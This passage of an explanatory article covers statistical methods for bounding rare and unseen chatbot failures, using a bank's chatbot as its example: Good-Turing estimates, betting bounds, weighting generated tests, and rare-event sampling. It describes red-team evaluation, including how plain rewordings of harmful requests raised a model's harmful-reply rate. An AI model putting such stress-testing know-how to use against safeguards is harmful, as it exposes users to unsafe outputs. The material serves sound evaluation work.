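I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate. Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni (2007), in *A Better Good-Turing Estimator for Sequence Probabilities*, give the general formula. After $n$ observations, all the species seen exactly $k$ times have a total probability of about

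$$\frac{(k+1)\,\varphi_{k+1}}{n},$$

where $\varphi_{k+1}$ is the number of species seen exactly $k+1$ times. For unseen species $k$ is 0, so the estimate is the number of species seen once, divided by the number of observations. In 2018 Marcel Böhme brought the idea to software testing, with program behaviours in place of species.

Say the bank draws 1,000 real sessions at random, finds at most one failure in each, and sorts the failures into modes. If 12 of the modes appear exactly once, the estimate is

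$$\frac{12}{1000} = 1.2\%.$$

This works because each session can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 999. Exactly 12 sessions, or 1.2%, contain a failure mode that none of the others contains, so the next session should reveal a new failure mode about as often.

The bank can't treat 1.2% as a guarantee. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) quotes a bound from Bubeck and colleagues for a sample of fixed size $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the unseen-failure probability is no higher than the Good-Turing estimate plus

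$$(1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{t}}.$$

For 1,000 sessions and 95% confidence, this margin is 16 percentage points. The bank's best guess is 1.2%, but on this basis it can only promise that the figure is below about 17%. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 255,000 sessions.

### Checking until the result looks good

The bank will probably work in batches. It might read 500 sessions, find the bound too high, then read 500 more and check again. This undermines the guarantee, because an ordinary 95% bound holds only if the tester fixed the sample size in advance.

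*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares the practice to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". The paper found it in most earlier methods for estimating how a system behaves from sampled runs, and it invalidates the proofs behind those methods. If 20 checks were independent and each had a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 64%. Checks on a growing set of sessions share data, so the real chance is lower, but it rises as the checks continue.

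One remedy is to split the 5% among all the checks, which is valid but wasteful. A better one is a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, so the tester can check as often as she likes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* uses a bet to construct such a bound for the unseen-failure probability.

*Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (2026) describes tests of this type as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1, bets part of it against a hypothesis at each new observation, and rejects the hypothesis once the wealth reaches $1/\delta$. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, and a 1939 result by Jean Ville shows that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

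Here is a simplified version for the bank:

1. The bank chooses a threshold of 10% and an error rate of 5%. The hypothesis it bets against is that the unseen-failure probability is still at least 10%.
2. Before each session, it bets that no new failure mode will appear. It picks a moderate stake, so that its wealth grows by 5% if it wins and shrinks by 45% if it loses. At a probability of exactly 10%, the bet breaks even on average.
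3. It draws a session at random and reads it. If there is a new failure mode, the bank loses the bet and adds the mode to its list of known ones.
4. It stops when its wealth reaches 20.

If nothing new ever appears, the bank stops after 62 sessions. Each new failure mode costs it about 13 more.

The argument relies on the fact that the unseen-failure probability can never rise, because a failure mode stops being unseen once somebody has seen it. If the probability is still at least 10% when the betting stops, it was at least 10% at every earlier bet. Every bet would then have been fair or unfavorable, and the bank would have had at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

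A stricter threshold takes longer. For a threshold of 1%, the bank would need at least 299 consecutive sessions with nothing new, even if it staked everything on each one.

In the paper's method, the tester gets a new upper bound on the probability of an unseen failure after every session and can stop as soon as it falls below her threshold. The researchers tested this on coding sessions from the SWE-Chat collection, with failures sorted into 538 categories. They had 5,001 sessions after filtering, set 40 aside and treated the other 4,961 as all the use there would ever be. Each trial drew 3,000 sessions from this pool at random, with replacement. Because the researchers knew how common every category was, they could calculate the true unseen-failure probability at each step and compare it with the bound.

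This is a good way to check the statistics, and a company could realistically review 3,000 sessions. A trial of that length also shows how demanding guarantees are. At 95% confidence, the bound from Bubeck and colleagues can't go below 9.2%, even if no category appears exactly once. The trials can't show whether next year's sessions will resemble this year's.

### What counts as new

The estimate also depends on how finely the bank sorts its failures. Suppose two of its 12 one-off modes are suspicion of an uncle's transfers and suspicion of wedding money from abroad. If a colleague files both under "foreign deposits", they become one mode seen twice, and the estimate drops from 1.2% to 1.0% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The bank should fix its sorting rules before it looks at the results, or at least report those rules.

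Errors by the judge can raise or lower the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags a few odd but harmless replies, each may look like a new failure mode and raise the estimate. In the LEST study, people confirmed few of the failures the classifiers flagged, so the effect could be large.

The opposite error is more worrying. If the judge doesn't count flattery as a failure, the bank might get a reassuringly low figure even though its chatbot flatters everyone. The unseen-failure probability covers failures that nobody has named, but only if the judge would count them as failures.

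### Tests that come from a generator

So far the bank has drawn its sessions from real use. A test generator writes a different mix of prompts, so a bound calculated from those prompts may not hold for customers' sessions.

To carry a bound from one to the other, the bank needs to compare how likely each input is in use and in testing. Call these probabilities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. If the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is never more than $M$, then for any set $S$ of inputs,

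$$P(S) \le M\,Q(S),$$

where $P(S)$ and $Q(S)$ are the chances that an input from use and from testing falls in the set. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* requires this ratio to be known and bounded. If the generator never writes about foreign deposits, then $q(x)$ is zero for those questions and no $M$ is large enough. The bank could run a million generated prompts without limiting the chance of failure there.

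There is a simple repair, which is to draw one test in five from real use. If $g(x)$ is the generator's probability of writing $x$, then

$$q(x) = 0.2\,p(x) + 0.8\,g(x) \ge 0.2\,p(x),$$

so the ratio can't exceed 5. Some invented shares show the effect:

| Subject | Share of use | Share of generated prompts | Ratio, generated prompts only | Ratio, one test in five from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
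| Repayments | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Mosques | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Foreign deposits | 1% | 0% | No limit | 5 |

The cap of 5 restores the guarantee, but with the cap alone, the generated prompts do not improve the bound. If 299 mixed tests reveal no new failure mode, the bank can bound the chance of an unseen failure at 1% for the mix, and therefore at 5% in use. But about 60 of those tests came from real customers, and 60 real customer sessions with no new failure mode would have given the same 5% bound without the other 239 tests.

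To do better, the bank would have to give each test its own weight, $p(x)/q(x)$, instead of using the worst-case weight for all of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this kind of weighting to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies to a particular prompt. They sample replies from a version of the model steered towards harm, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. They can also mix the original model into the steered one, which keeps the weights finite for the same reason that the bank's one test in five does.

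Angell and colleagues can calculate their weights because both sets of probabilities come from language models. Nobody has a formula for the chance that a real customer types a particular sentence. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) list the need for exact input probabilities as a drawback of weighting inputs. They add that for the rarest events, a search often finds no input that causes the event, so the estimate is zero.

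The bank could weight its tests by subject instead of by sentence. If 1% of customers mention foreign deposits and 20% of its tests do, each of those tests gets a weight of 0.05. This is practical, but it assumes that the generated questions about foreign deposits cause the same failures as the real ones.

A generator can help more directly by finding failure modes, since a mode is no longer unseen once any prompt has revealed it. Suppose generated prompts had already exposed 7 of the bank's 12 one-off modes. Only 5 of the 1,000 sessions would have been surprises, and the estimate would fall to 0.5%. That estimate is fair only if the bank keeps those sessions from whoever instructs the generator, because that person could otherwise direct it to the modes in them.

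### What a clean result proves

Many safety tests end with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much such a result should change our confidence that the chatbot is safe.

Suppose there are two possibilities. Either the chatbot is unsafe and fails on a share $p_u$ of the test prompts, or it is acceptably safe and fails on a smaller share $p_s$. If $n$ independent prompts all get good replies, the likelihood ratio is

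$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

The tester multiplies her earlier odds that the chatbot is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten. The table applies if the unsafe chatbot fails twice as often as the safe one.

| Unsafe rate and safe rate | Ratio after 520 clean replies | Ratio after one failure in 520 | Clean replies for a tenfold cut |
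|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 | About 4,600 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 | About 46,000 |

Suppose the bank starts with a 50% chance that the chatbot is unsafe. At the 1% rate, 458 clean replies reduce that chance to 9%. At the 0.1% rate, 520 clean replies reduce it only to 44%, which shouldn't change many decisions.

The column for one failure shows that, at the 1% rate, a single failure in 520 prompts is evidence that the chatbot is safe, because an unsafe one would have failed about five times. At the 0.01% rate, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the chatbot is unsafe and is about 26 times as informative as a clean result. Whatever the rate, no number of clean replies can prove that the chatbot is incapable of a failure, but one failure that the tester can reproduce proves that it is capable of it.

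These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts in safety tests often aren't. If the 520 prompts are really 52 ideas with ten rewordings each, and the rewordings always succeed or fail together, the bank has only 52 independent trials. At the 1% rate, the ratio is then 0.77 instead of 0.07. Similarly, if the judge misses half of all failures, the rates of 1% and 0.5% look like 0.5% and 0.25%, and 520 clean replies give a ratio of 0.27.

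For the same reason, a high attack success rate doesn't make a good test. Suppose one attack gets a bad reply 90% of the time from safe and unsafe chatbots alike. The bank can't learn from the result which kind of chatbot it has. If another attack works on 10% of tries against an unsafe chatbot and 1% against a safe one, a single success multiplies the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by ten. A bank choosing between generators should therefore try both on a chatbot it knows to be bad and on one it trusts, and prefer the generator whose prompts better distinguish the two chatbots.

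### Failures too rare to sample

Rare failures matter when a model has many users. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a failure that happens once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. But they say a reliable estimate of even a one-in-100,000 failure rate may take about a million samples.

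*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how testing with too few tries can leave an improvement undetected. The researchers trained a small model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 tries each, the original and the trained model typically made no mistakes. Zero failures in 2,000 tries is compatible with any failure rate up to about 0.15%, so the researchers couldn't tell that the training had helped until they had run a few hundred thousand tries.

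Their remedy is to reverse the change that training made to the model's word probabilities, and to keep going past the original model until mistakes are frequent enough to count. From those mistakes they estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the reversal is weakened, then work back to the rate for the trained model. About 1,000 labelled replies were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method can go wrong when a failure takes several forms, because the reversal doesn't always bring out all of them. It also needs the full word probabilities of both models, which a bank that rents its chatbot is unlikely to have.

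An accurate failure rate for one prompt may not predict the rate for another. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct measurement, which let them study how wording affects the rate. They had another model reword harmful requests with no attempt at trickery. For one request to demean a person, the worst of 25 rewordings raised their estimate for a small Qwen model from zero to 14%.

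Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation between prompts to forecast what will happen with far more of them. For each prompt in a small set, they estimate the chance $p$ of a bad reply, which may be tiny. They then convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the number of prompts on the other. In practice, this means that the exponent of the worst prompt's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented case, it shrinks by a third:

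| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one gets a bad reply |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1,000 (measured) | $10^{-4}$ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts can help decide whether a risk is worth worrying about, but they are too rough to guarantee safety. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful reply. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

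### Climbing to a rare event

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RareTrap, a method that requires only a model's replies, so a bank could use it on a rented chatbot. They point out that automated red-teaming finds extreme failures without estimating how probable they are, while deployment simulation preserves the probabilities but can't resolve very rare events. RareTrap reaches a rare event in steps.

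One of their experiments looked for very long replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They began with 1,000 prompts and found that the worst tenth drew replies of at least 492 tokens. They made small random changes to those prompts, keeping only changes that left the reply above 492 tokens, until they had another 1,000. The worst tenth of these reached 1,022 tokens, and the worst tenth of the next set reached 2,243. In the last set, 23.3% reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The probability is the product of the steps:

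$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.233 = 0.000233.$$

This took 3,700 prompts. With direct sampling, the same number would probably have produced one such reply or none.

However, the probability applies only to the mix of prompts the researchers defined. They create their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from another model's vocabulary, and few customers write like that. When they changed which model supplied the vocabulary, the estimated chance of a very long reply from one Nemotron model fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues say their figures don't estimate how often a failure will happen in deployment. The method also works only for failures that come in degrees. A reply can get longer little by little, but a chatbot may show no sign of being close to telling a man whether his brother's mortgage was approved until it does.

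### Rare, severe and unnamed

All of these rare-event methods need somebody to define the failure so that a program can recognise it or a judge can score it. The Good-Turing estimate and the betting method don't need that definition in advance, but they need far too many sessions to establish very low rates. Neither group therefore offers a practical bound on a failure that is both undefined and very rare. The general reason, given by Kueffner and colleagues, is that without further assumptions no finite sample can rule out an event of arbitrarily small probability.

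The unseen-failure probability also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. The bank might accept a clumsy greeting in one session in a thousand, but require that a leak of every customer's file occur in fewer than one session in a million. To establish that limit with 95% confidence from sampling alone, it would have to read about 3 million sessions without finding a new failure mode. At 10,000 sessions a day, collecting them would take 300 days, and the bank would have to start again whenever it changed the chatbot.
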